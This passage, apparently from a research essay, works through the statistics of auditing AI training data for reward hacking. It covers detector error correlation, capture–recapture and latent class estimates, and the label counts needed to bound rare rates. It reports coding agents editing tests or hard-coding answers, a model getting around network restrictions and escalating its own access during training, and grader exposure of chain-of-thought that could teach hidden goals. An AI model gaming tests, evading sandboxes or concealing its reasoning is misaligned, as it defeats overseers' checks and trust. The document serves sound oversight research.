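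These figures require errors that are independent given the truth. That means B catches 70% of the contaminated trajectories that A caught and also 70% of those that A missed, and B's false alarms are no more common on clean trajectories that A flagged than on other clean ones. Without this assumption, the individual error rates only set limits:

| | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
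| Sensitivity, either-rule | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Sensitivity, both-rule | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate, either-rule | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| False positive rate, both-rule | 0 | 0.0025% | 0.5% |

The either-rule's sensitivity is 0.80 if B catches nothing that A misses, and 1 if B catches everything that A misses. Where it falls between those limits depends on the covariance c between the two detectors' verdicts on contaminated trajectories:

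sensitivity of the both-rule = Se_A × Se_B + c

sensitivity of the either-rule = Se_A + Se_B − Se_A × Se_B − c

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) gives the upper limit for c as the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. Here the limit is 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.14, and a c of 0.14 lowers the either-rule's sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.80.

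The both-rule's false positive rate is much more sensitive to correlation between the detectors. If their verdicts on clean trajectories correlate at only 0.1, the rate rises from 0.0025% to about 0.052%, and the 25 false alarms become about 520. An auditor who assumed independence and put the resulting flags into the correction formula would estimate a contamination rate of 0.21% instead of 0.126%.

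### Estimating how many both detectors missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture–recapture, can estimate the number of contaminated trajectories from two detectors' flags once a reviewer has removed the false alarms.

Suppose A finds 60 contaminated trajectories and B finds 50, with 30 on both lists. B found 30 of A's 60, so it appears to catch half of all contamination. If B's 50 finds are half of the total, the total is 100. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

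total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different trajectories, so the estimate implies that both detectors missed 20. Getting this number doesn't require reading any unflagged trajectories, which makes the method tempting when they are numerous and almost all clean. Medical data often have the same form. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that researchers usually apply the confirmatory procedure only to people with at least one positive test.

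The Lincoln–Petersen estimate tends to be too high when few finds are shared, and it divides by zero when none are. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

total = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (30 + 1) − 1 = 99.4

The standard error is about 8, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 84 to 115.

Now suppose the dataset contains another 100 contaminated trajectories of a kind that neither detector can detect. A still finds 60 and B finds 50, with 30 found by both. The estimate stays at 100 with the same interval, although the true total is 200, and no statistic computed from the two lists could reveal the error.

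Partial blindness also distorts the estimate, in a direction that depends on how the detectors' strengths overlap. Take 200 contaminated trajectories, half of them test tampering and half hard-coded answers:

| Detectors | A finds | B finds | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch 90% of tampering and 10% of hard-coding | 100 | 100 | 82 | 118 | 122 |
| A catches 80% of tampering and 10% of hard-coding, B the reverse | 90 | 90 | 16 | 164 | 506 |

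The specialists in the bottom row are better at finding cheating, since together they find 164 of the 200 cheating trajectories, but they give the worse estimate of the total. Estimating each kind of cheating separately gives the correct total of 200 in both rows, but this method can't account for a kind that neither detector finds.

### Estimating the error rates without labels

Latent class models go further and do without reviewers altogether. They treat the truth about each trajectory as a hidden (latent) variable and estimate the contamination rate and every detector's error rates from the pattern of flags alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method of this kind for patient records, where observers could disagree and nobody knew the true answer. Applied to trajectories, it works roughly as follows:

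1. Give each trajectory a starting probability of being contaminated, such as the share of detectors that flagged it.
2. Use those probabilities as weights to calculate the contamination rate and each detector's sensitivity and false positive rate.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate each trajectory's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A third detector, C, added to the running example has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.5%. If all three detectors make independent errors, a trajectory that only A flagged has a 2% probability of being contaminated. The probability is 92% if A and B flagged it but C did not, and 99.97% if all three flagged it.

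The data can determine all these rates only if they provide at least as many independent values as there are unknowns. Two detectors produce four patterns of flags (both, A only, B only, neither), but only three of the four shares are independent because they add up to 1. There are five unknowns (the contamination rate, two sensitivities and two false positive rates), so one dataset and two detectors are not enough.

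Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three free counts, making six. If the tests have the same error rates in both, the unknowns are two disease rates and four error rates, also six. In general, R detectors applied to S populations give

free counts = (2^R − 1) × S

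unknowns = 2R + S

Three detectors on a single dataset have seven of each.

Having as many counts as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient for estimating the unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind the two-population design: the disease rates differ, the tests work equally well in both populations, and their errors are independent given the truth. If the rates were equal, the second population would give the same equations as the first. Rates that differ only slightly are almost as bad. If two halves of the running example's dataset had rates of 0.10% and 0.15%, A's flagged fraction would differ between them by 0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.015 points.

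For trajectories, the two populations could be two environments or an early and a late stage of training. The assumption that error rates are equal across the two populations is doubtful here, because whatever makes cheating more common in one environment probably also changes what kind of cheating occurs there.

Each solution also has a counterpart in which the contaminated and clean labels are swapped and every detector is usually wrong. Hui and Walter rule out this counterpart by requiring sensitivity to exceed the false positive rate.

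With three detectors, the calculation can be written out. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance (2007)* derives formulas that infer the disease rate and the error rates from the associations between two and three tests at a time. If errors are independent given the truth, any covariance between the flags of A and B comes from the mixture of contaminated and clean trajectories:

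covariance of A and B = π(1 − π) × (Se_A − FPR_A) × (Se_B − FPR_B)

The three pairs of detectors give three such equations, the association among all three gives one more, and their flagged fractions give the last three. Independence identifies the model because it lets the calculation count all the agreement between detectors as a sign of contamination.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. These miss rates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% observed among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis. However, *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests (2022)* gives these two tests as an example of likely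 dependence, because both rely on the antibody reaction to tuberculin.

Both tests were so sensitive that the covariance between their errors among true cases could not exceed 0.03. Dependence could therefore have had little effect on the estimates, so the good match doesn't show that the errors were independent. For A and B, the covariance limit is higher, at 0.14.

### What dependence does to the estimates

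The table shows what a latent class model that assumes independence would estimate from A, B and C on a dataset large enough to make chance unimportant:

| What the detectors share | True rate | Estimated rate | Estimated sensitivities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors beyond chance | 0.126% | 0.126% | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| A and B miss many of the same contaminated trajectories (correlation 0.38) | 0.126% | 0.112% | 0.90, 0.79, 0.60 |
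| A and B raise some of the same false alarms (correlation 0.1) | 0.126% | 0.216% | 0.80, 0.70, 0.35 |
| All three flag half the contamination no more often than clean work | 0.252% | 0.126% | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |

Shared misses make A and B look more sensitive than they are and lower the estimated rate. Shared false alarms distort the estimates more when contamination is rare. The model counts them as contamination that C missed, so the estimated rate rises by 70% and C looks like a poor detector even though it made no unusual errors. The estimates in the last row are identical to those in the first, although the true rate is twice as high.

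In all four rows the fitted model reproduces the seven free counts exactly, so a test of fit would find no discrepancy. An analyst could add two covariances for A and B, one for contaminated trajectories and one for clean ones, but the model would then have nine unknowns and only seven counts, and many combinations of contamination and dependence would fit the data equally well.

Four detectors give 15 free counts for nine unknowns, so the extra counts can be used to check the model's fit. Okkaoglu and colleagues tested how well such checks work by simulating 504,000 datasets in which two of four tests were correlated among diseased people, then fitting a model that assumed independence. The model overestimated the sensitivities of the correlated tests by a median of 0.094, and sometimes by as much as 0.4, and it underestimated the disease rate. The fit checks detected a problem in 65% to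 74% of datasets, but they identified the correct pair of tests in only 10% to 12% and wrongly flagged the other two tests in 50% to 65%.

The disease rates in that simulation were 20% and 50%, so the errors may differ in size when contamination is rare, but the dependence will probably still be difficult to find. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, had already shown that, with few tests, comparing how well models fit the data may not distinguish one dependence structure from another, even though the structures imply different sensitivities and disease rates. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling the structures apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer.

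Statisticians disagree somewhat about how to handle dependence between tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for dependence even when it may not be present, because the more general model lost little precision in their simulations. But they knew which tests to group: four blood tests that worked alike, and a culture that worked differently. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, also got large improvements when they specified the correct pairs of dependent tests. When they included every possible pair and used priors that pull small effects towards zero, the results were reasonable if the dependence was confined to either diseased or healthy people. With more complex dependence, the models often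 failed to converge.

The medical literature also suggests likely sources of dependence between detectors. Keddie and colleagues point out that severe infections are easier for every test to detect, tests using the same mechanism tend to err together, and another parasite can cause false positives on several tests at once. Similarly, blatant cheating may be easy for every detector to catch, and all of them may flag an honest but messy failure.

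### Three kinds of detector in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared detectors that work in quite different ways. They gave three commercial coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) 154 hard programming problems, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. Three kinds of detector then looked for cheating:

- Held-out tests flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed at least one of up to ten hidden ones.
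- A file check flagged any change to the test files, or their deletion.
- Language-model judges read the problem and the final solution, but not the test cases.

Reviewers read every submission that at least one detector flagged, along with solutions that GPT-5, one of the judges, had marked as heuristic and that passed every test. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked the other submissions and assumed they were clean. A cheat that escaped every detector would therefore usually count as honest work, and any such cheats would make all the measured sensitivities too high.

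The results by agent add up to 14 confirmed hacks. The held-out tests flagged seven of these. Four others passed both the visible and held-out tests, and in the other three the agent cheated but still failed the visible tests. The held-out tests also flagged seven submissions that were not hacks: three slow but correct programs, one that missed an edge case, and three heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general.

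The file check flagged six submissions, all by Gemini. In five, the agent had deleted the test files after passing the tests, which the reviewers considered undesirable but not a hack. In the sixth, it had edited the testing script and removed a time limit, which they counted as a hack. The solution was correct, so the held-out tests could not catch the hack, and the judges saw only the solution and had no evidence of the edit.

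Gabor and colleagues tested seven models as judges on 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, and call the judges highly effective in unambiguous cases. GPT-5 caught all four hacks on problems with a clear specification and raised one false alarm. But detecting every hack in so small a sample is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. They report 12 hacks in the 308 submissions, but their breakdown by agent gives 11.

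Capture–recapture estimates are imprecise when the counts are this small, as the same four hacks show. GPT-5 found all four and the held-out tests found two of them, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 4 × 2 / 2 = 4, which implies that none were missed. This estimate relies on GPT-5 having caught both of the hacks that the tests found. A judge with a sensitivity of 22% would also catch both about 5% of the time, and at that sensitivity four finds would imply about 18 hacks.

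The judges had more trouble with problems whose tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex and Claude Code produced seven hacks on such problems. Six of the judges missed two hacks each, and the seventh missed three. Many of the judges missed the hack on the same problem, which had an incorrect test case. The agent had fitted its code to the wrong answer, which looked like an honest mistake to judges that could not see the test. Adding more judges with the same evidence would probably not have helped, but showing them the test cases might have.

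### How often language-model judges make the same errors

Recent measurements of shared errors come mostly from tasks other than detecting cheating. These measurements use the effective sample size formula for clustered samples, with judges in place of attempts, to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence. People also disagree on some of these items, but differences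 in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

Other panels show the same pattern:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

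*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. The three frontier models were right 91–93% of the time but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies did not help. Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check labels for e-commerce data, the correlation was lower between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but judges from different families still shared a lot of error.

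These studies combine all errors in one figure, so they don't show whether the judges share false alarms on clean trajectories, which is what matters for an audit. Their judges were also wrong far more often than a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate. If A and B shared false alarms to the same degree as the three frontier judges shared errors, the both-rule would raise about 2,800 false alarms on the running example instead of 25, and its precision would fall from 97% to 20%. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, but even that would mean about 370 false alarms.

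Weighting the judges' votes recovers little of the accuracy a panel loses when its judges make the same errors. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The best single judge matched or beat the nine-judge panel. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel outperformed each of its members, so a panel can still be useful, but an auditor shouldn't treat its unanimous verdicts as near-certain.

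The average correlation between judges also doesn't show which judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

### Choosing detectors and checking for shared errors

Detectors are most likely to fail on different trajectories when they use different evidence. In EvilGenie, the file check caught an edit that neither the held-out tests nor the judges could have caught. Held-out tests often expose hard-coded answers, which a file check cannot catch if the agent leaves the tests alone. Two judges given the same prompt and log are a weaker combination, even if they come from different companies.

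Adding judges to make a panel more independent can lower its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges and three Gemini models to a panel of three frontier judges. This raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.4 to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

An auditor can check for shared false alarms by reading only 100 trajectories, chosen at random from those that both detectors flagged. In the running example, about 97 of them would be contaminated if the detectors' errors were independent, but only about 57 if the false alarms had a correlation of 0.1. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to distinguish these two cases.

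To check whether two detectors miss the same trajectories, auditors need trajectories known to be contaminated, such as those used to calibrate each detector. If A catches 80 of 100 and B catches 70, independence predicts that both catch about 56, give or take four. If they both catch 66, the covariance is 0.10, and flagging a trajectory when either detector does has a sensitivity of 0.84 instead of 0.94. *Ausvet's Compare two tests*, an online calculator, computes these covariances from cases of known status. Auditors should calculate the covariance separately for each kind of cheating, as with a single detector's sensitivity, because mixing easy and hard kinds can make the detectors' results correlated even if they are independent within each kind.

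Labelling a small random sample of the dataset helps much less here than in medicine. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a follow-up by Albert and Dodd found that having a definitive diagnosis for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence between the tests' errors. In the running example, labelling 1% of the dataset means reading 10,000 trajectories, of which about 13 would be contaminated. Both detectors would miss about one of those 13 if their errors are independent, and two or three if B catches nothing that A misses. These counts are too small to distinguish the two cases, so the upper bound on the contamination rate still has to come from labelling trajectories that no detector flagged.

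## What a feasible audit can say about very small rates

Each tenfold cut in the target rate multiplies the time spent reading trajectories by ten. The table assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each trajectory and works 1,600 hours a year. The label counts come from the exact version of the rule of three, so they suffice only if the audit finds no contaminated trajectories.

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean labels needed | Reviewer hours | Years of one reviewer's work |
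|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 | 0.3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 | 3 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 50,000 | 31 |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 500,000 | 312 |

Five reviewers could finish the 0.1% audit in under three weeks and the 0.01% audit in about seven months. Almost no team of human readers could finish the audits in the last two rows.

A developer should therefore plan an audit that can pass even if it finds a few contaminated trajectories. In the running example, the true rate is 0.025% after the developer deletes every flagged trajectory. At that rate, an audit of 2,995 trajectories with a 0.1% target passes only 47% of the time. Labeling 6,300 trajectories and allowing up to two contaminated ones raises the chance of passing to 79% and takes about 1,050 hours.

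Suppose that only 10 of 1,000,000 trajectories are contaminated. A random sample covering a share f of the dataset misses all ten with probability about (1 − f)^10. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample must cover about 26% of the dataset, or roughly 259,000 trajectories and 43,000 hours of reading. The 500-hour audit has about a 3% chance of including any of the ten.

A language model can do most of the reading if people check what it flags. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a scan of 300,000 clean trajectories raises about 1,500 false alarms. Checking those takes 250 hours, while reading every trajectory would take 50,000. But the resulting bound depends on the assumed sensitivity. If the auditor assumes 0.8 and the true sensitivity is 0.08, the correct bound is ten times the reported one.

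### The smallest audit that could work

A better sampling method would still require most of this labeling. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study how many labels it takes to bound the number of relevant documents a filter misses when it chooses documents for review, as in a legal case. For trajectories, the filter is a detector, and the missed documents are the contaminated trajectories it did not flag.

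Labels on flagged trajectories alone provably give no useful bound. The flags and those labels could be the same whether the unflagged trajectories were all clean or all contaminated, so any procedure that works in both cases has to allow for the possibility that they are all contaminated.

Their main result concerns the unflagged pool, which contains N₀ trajectories. The auditor wants to certify that fewer than m of them are contaminated. The audit may wrongly give that certificate with probability at most δ when m or more are contaminated, and it must give the certificate with probability at least 1 − β when none are. On a pool with no contamination, any such audit has to label, on average, at least

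(1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m

unflagged trajectories. The proof compares two runs of the same audit:

1. Run the audit on a clean pool. It labels T trajectories and passes with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Contaminate m trajectories in the pool, chosen at random, and run the audit again with the same random choices. Unless it draws one of the m, it sees the same labels as before, so it takes the same steps and passes again.
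3. The chance that it draws one of them is at most m × T / N₀.
4. The audit therefore passes the contaminated pool with probability at least (1 − β) − m × (average T) / N₀. Validity requires this to be no more than δ, and rearranging gives the minimum.

A simple random sample with no finds needs about (N₀/m) × ln(1/δ) labels. The logarithm belongs to the cost of this particular audit and is not part of the proven minimum. With δ = 5% and β = 20%, the two figures differ by a factor of about four at most. In the running example, where 994,000 trajectories are unflagged, they are:

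| To certify fewer than this many missed | Proven minimum, average labels | Simple audit with no finds | Hours for the simple audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 2,970 | 500 |
| 100 | 7,500 | 29,300 | 4,900 |
| 10 | 75,000 | 257,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 746,000 | 944,000 | 157,000 |

Part of the gap comes from audits that technically meet both requirements but that nobody would accept. In the last row, an auditor could reach the minimum by certifying without looking 5% of the time, refusing without looking 20% of the time, and reading the entire pool the rest of the time.

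The theorem assumes error-free labels and a detector that the developer fixed before anyone saw the audit's labels. It covers audits that use earlier labels to choose the next trajectory, and audits that also label every flagged trajectory. The guarantee must hold wherever the missed trajectories are. An auditor who assumes that missed contamination has higher detector scores than honest work could use fewer labels, but the certificate would be invalid if some kind of cheating had low scores.

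Because of the ratio N₀/m, certifying the same limit on the number of contaminated trajectories takes more labels in a larger dataset. Suppose 250 were enough to change a model however much clean data surrounded them, as in the backdoor experiments by Souly and others. Certifying fewer than 250 takes about 12,000 labels, or 2,000 hours, in a dataset of one million. In a dataset of 100 million, it takes 1.2 million labels, or 200,000 hours. Nobody has shown that 250 applies to cheating by agents, but if the number of bad examples matters more than their share, large datasets are much harder to certify.

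Developers often want to compare several detector thresholds before choosing one. Certifying ten thresholds at a 0.1% target, with the 5% error allowance split among them, takes 5,296 clean labels per threshold instead of 2,995. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a way to avoid the extra labels when the developer sets the target in advance. The auditor starts with the threshold that flags the most, moves to those that flag progressively less, and stops at the first failure. The number of missed trajectories can only grow as the thresholds flag less, so a false certificate requires the first unacceptable threshold to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time.

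### Looking for many kinds of behaviour at once

An auditor looking for behaviour that nobody has described yet may need to see it several times before recognising it as a pattern. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, accounted for this in setting a threshold for audits at OpenAI. Their method has an unreleased model write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model, then uses the results to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release. They also checked real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, having first calculated the lowest rate at which they could expect to notice one.

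The threshold is the smallest rate θ that satisfies

Pr[ Binomial(N, θ) < r ] ≤ α / M

where N is the number of conversations, r is the number of occurrences required, α is the permitted chance of error and M is the largest number of new kinds the auditor allows for. With N of about 700,000, r = 10, α = 5% and M = 10, the threshold is 0.00286%, or 20 occurrences expected in the sample. The ten-occurrence requirement accounts for most of the increase over the rule of three:

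| | One kind of behaviour | Ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence is enough | 3.0/N | 5.3/N |
| Ten occurrences needed | 15.7/N | 20.0/N |

Allowing for a hundred kinds would raise the last figure only to 23.7/N. At these settings, a threshold of 0.01% needs 200,000 trajectories, which only an automated auditor could read.

The calculation assumes that the auditor never overlooks a kind of behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for this is one retrospective case, in which the automated audit would have caught "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, because it rests on one relatively common behaviour. If the auditor recognised only half of all occurrences and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double, and a behaviour it never recognised would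 go undetected however common it was.

Simulation adds its own error. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate after release was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain a 21-fold gap, and Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. For such failures, they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias. This is the same idea as sampling by detector score, and it has the same weakness when the score is low.

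### The training review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, gives contamination rates from a real training run. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised each transcript in stages and rated how surprising or concerning the summarised behaviour was. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts.

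Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The review tool also flagged about 0.2% of episodes for a broader behaviour, in which the model gave itself more access to its environment after being blocked.

The sample was large enough to make chance a minor concern. If it contained 300,000 independent episodes, the sampling error would be:

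| Behaviour | Reported rate | Episodes in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access escalation | 0.2% | 600 | 0.18% to 0.22% |
| Attempt to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 150 | 0.042% to 0.059% |
| Successful attempt | 0.01% | 30 | 0.007% to 0.014% |

Clustering would widen these intervals. With the design effect of 6.7 from the earlier example of 20 attempts per task, the interval for attempts would run from about 0.03% to 0.07%, which is still informative.

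The review tool's errors could matter far more. The card's account of the review gives neither a sensitivity nor a false positive rate. Putting the 0.2% of flagged episodes into the correction formula shows how much depends on them:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Corrected rate of access escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0 |
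| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Misses are more likely than false alarms to have survived the review. People can read 150 suspected network bypasses in 25 hours, and a command that reaches a forbidden address is fairly easy to confirm. If the researchers checked them all, the 0.05% includes few false alarms and is better read as a minimum. But a summary of a long transcript can easily omit one command, and the researchers would then have had no reason to open that transcript. If the sensitivity were 0.2, the true rate of attempts would be 0.25%.

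Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document, describes a red-teaming exercise that tested one key component of the training monitor. Such tests are the right kind of evidence, but the detection rate they measure applies only to that component and the test cases used. Extending it to the whole review would also require knowing how the other stages perform. Having people read 3,000 randomly chosen episodes that the tool had passed would take 500 hours and limit the missed contamination to 0.1%, whatever the tool's sensitivity. That bound is still too loose to confirm the figures for the behaviours reported at 0.05% and 0.01%.

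The card reports still smaller rates from automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitor found clearly dishonest behaviour, such as planting a vulnerability in software and then claiming to have discovered it, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. Human readers would need about 1.5 million clean labels, or 250,000 hours of work, to establish an upper bound that low. The figure is therefore best understood as how often the monitor caught such behaviour.

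Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the model for misalignment before allowing it into internal coding tools. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Among the reasons Anthropic gives are that the worst behaviours were rare, that very long transcripts are hard to simulate, and that a small test group could produce only a limited range of situations. More transcripts would have helped with the rarity but not with the other two problems.

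### Faults that a full scan can count

Some contamination leaves an exact trace in the training system's records, so auditors can count it instead of estimating it from a sample. One example is when graders see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Developers try to prevent this because training that rewards or penalises the reasoning could teach a model to leave out its real intentions.

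Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a similar problem at OpenAI, which built a system to detect chain-of-thought grading automatically and scanned its past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

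In these cases, a program can check every episode to see whether a particular text was part of a grader's input. A complete scan has no sampling error, so even one case in a billion would show up. The scan can still miss cases if records are missing, or if the reasoning reached the grader by a route that the program doesn't check. To catch unknown routes as well, Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in random trajectories and seeing whether the reward changes by more than its normal variation.

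Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have been enough to find the larger fault, provided the reader knew what to look for. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is about one in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, concentrated near the end of training. A sample of 100 would have missed that error at least 99% of the time. Late episodes may have more influence on the finished model, so Redwood Research proposes directing some audits at such parts of training.

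Counting the exposed trajectories doesn't show whether the exposure did harm. Redwood Research's review describes a scenario in which the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goals while still having them. The affected grader scored 1.5% of all trajectories, so the scenario involves 1.5 in 100,000 (the review misprints this as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high).

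In a million trajectories, that would be 15. An auditor sampling from the whole million would have to read about 181,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. But the scan has already identified the 15,000 trajectories that the affected grader scored, and a sample of about 2,700 from those gives the same chance. This cuts the reading time from 30,000 hours to 450. An exact record of where a fault could have acted can therefore make a very small rate feasible to detect, even if a human reader still has to recognise the harmful cases.

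OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The review mostly supports OpenAI's view that the exposure probably did little damage. Its remaining concern is that a tiny share of a huge modern training run may still be more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on this question have used. Most of the experiments OpenAI described had more affected samples than the released models did, but they tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, so they don't show how little training it takes to suppress a rare admission.

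### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with flight-critical software, for which safety standards call for failure rates around one in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't demonstrate such a rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because nobody can verify at such low rates that the programs fail independently. Combining detectors raises the same difficulty, because they may share blind spots.

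Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For someone who starts with no particular knowledge, a long period without failures supports only a modest prediction about the future. The same holds for trajectories. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next n trajectories are all clean, after n clean ones, is

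(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is about one half. After 3,000 clean trajectories, the probability that all the remaining 997,000 in a dataset of a million are clean is only 0.3%.

Before an audit, a developer may have read thousands of earlier trajectories from the same pipeline, closed known loopholes, or made the test files impossible to edit. A claim of a very small rate can depend almost entirely on this earlier evidence. Under the Beta(1, b) prior from the discussion of zero-find audits, b is roughly the number of comparable trajectories already read. A developer who then reads 3,000 more, finds no contamination, and claims a rate below 0.001% needs b to be about 297,000, so the earlier evidence provides 99% of the support for the claim.

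Evidence about how the pipeline works can be more efficient than that, if a fault would cause cheating often enough for the audit to detect. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a software change has closed a loophole, and knows that agents would otherwise exploit it in 0.1% of trajectories. After 3,000 clean labels, the probability that the loophole is still open falls from 10% to 0.5%. The expected rate of cheating through it is then about 0.0005%, far lower than anyone could establish from the sample alone. If an open loophole would produce cheating in only 0.01% of trajectories, the same audit lowers the probability only to 7.6%. The calculation also covers only the loophole the developer had in mind.

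Anthropic uses evidence about its process in this way. It argues that Claude Mythos Preview has no dangerous, consistently pursued goals partly because earlier models from a similar pipeline showed no sign of them after release. It gives this argument less weight than before because the new model's capabilities improved by more than in previous releases. Anthropic also checks training environments for loopholes before using them, and has found and fixed numerous problems this way. But it hasn't measured how well the checks work, and the network bypasses in training showed that some faulty environments got through. A prior based on those checks alone could hardly support a rate of 0.001%.

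Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining evidence from several sources allows stronger claims than testing alone, but thought the gain too small to reach the most extreme targets. The same seems true for trajectories, though developers may have less need of such targets. One failure can bring down an aircraft, but one contaminated trajectory among a million probably has little effect on a model. If the damage depends on the share of bad examples, a bound of 0.01% may be good enough.

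### Contamination that reviewers cannot recognise

The label counts in this section are correct only if reviewers recognise every contaminated trajectory they read. If they recognise only half, the audit needs twice as many labels for the same bound. If they recognise none, they will mark every trajectory clean whatever the contamination rate, so neither 3,000 labels nor a review of the whole dataset can bound the rate.

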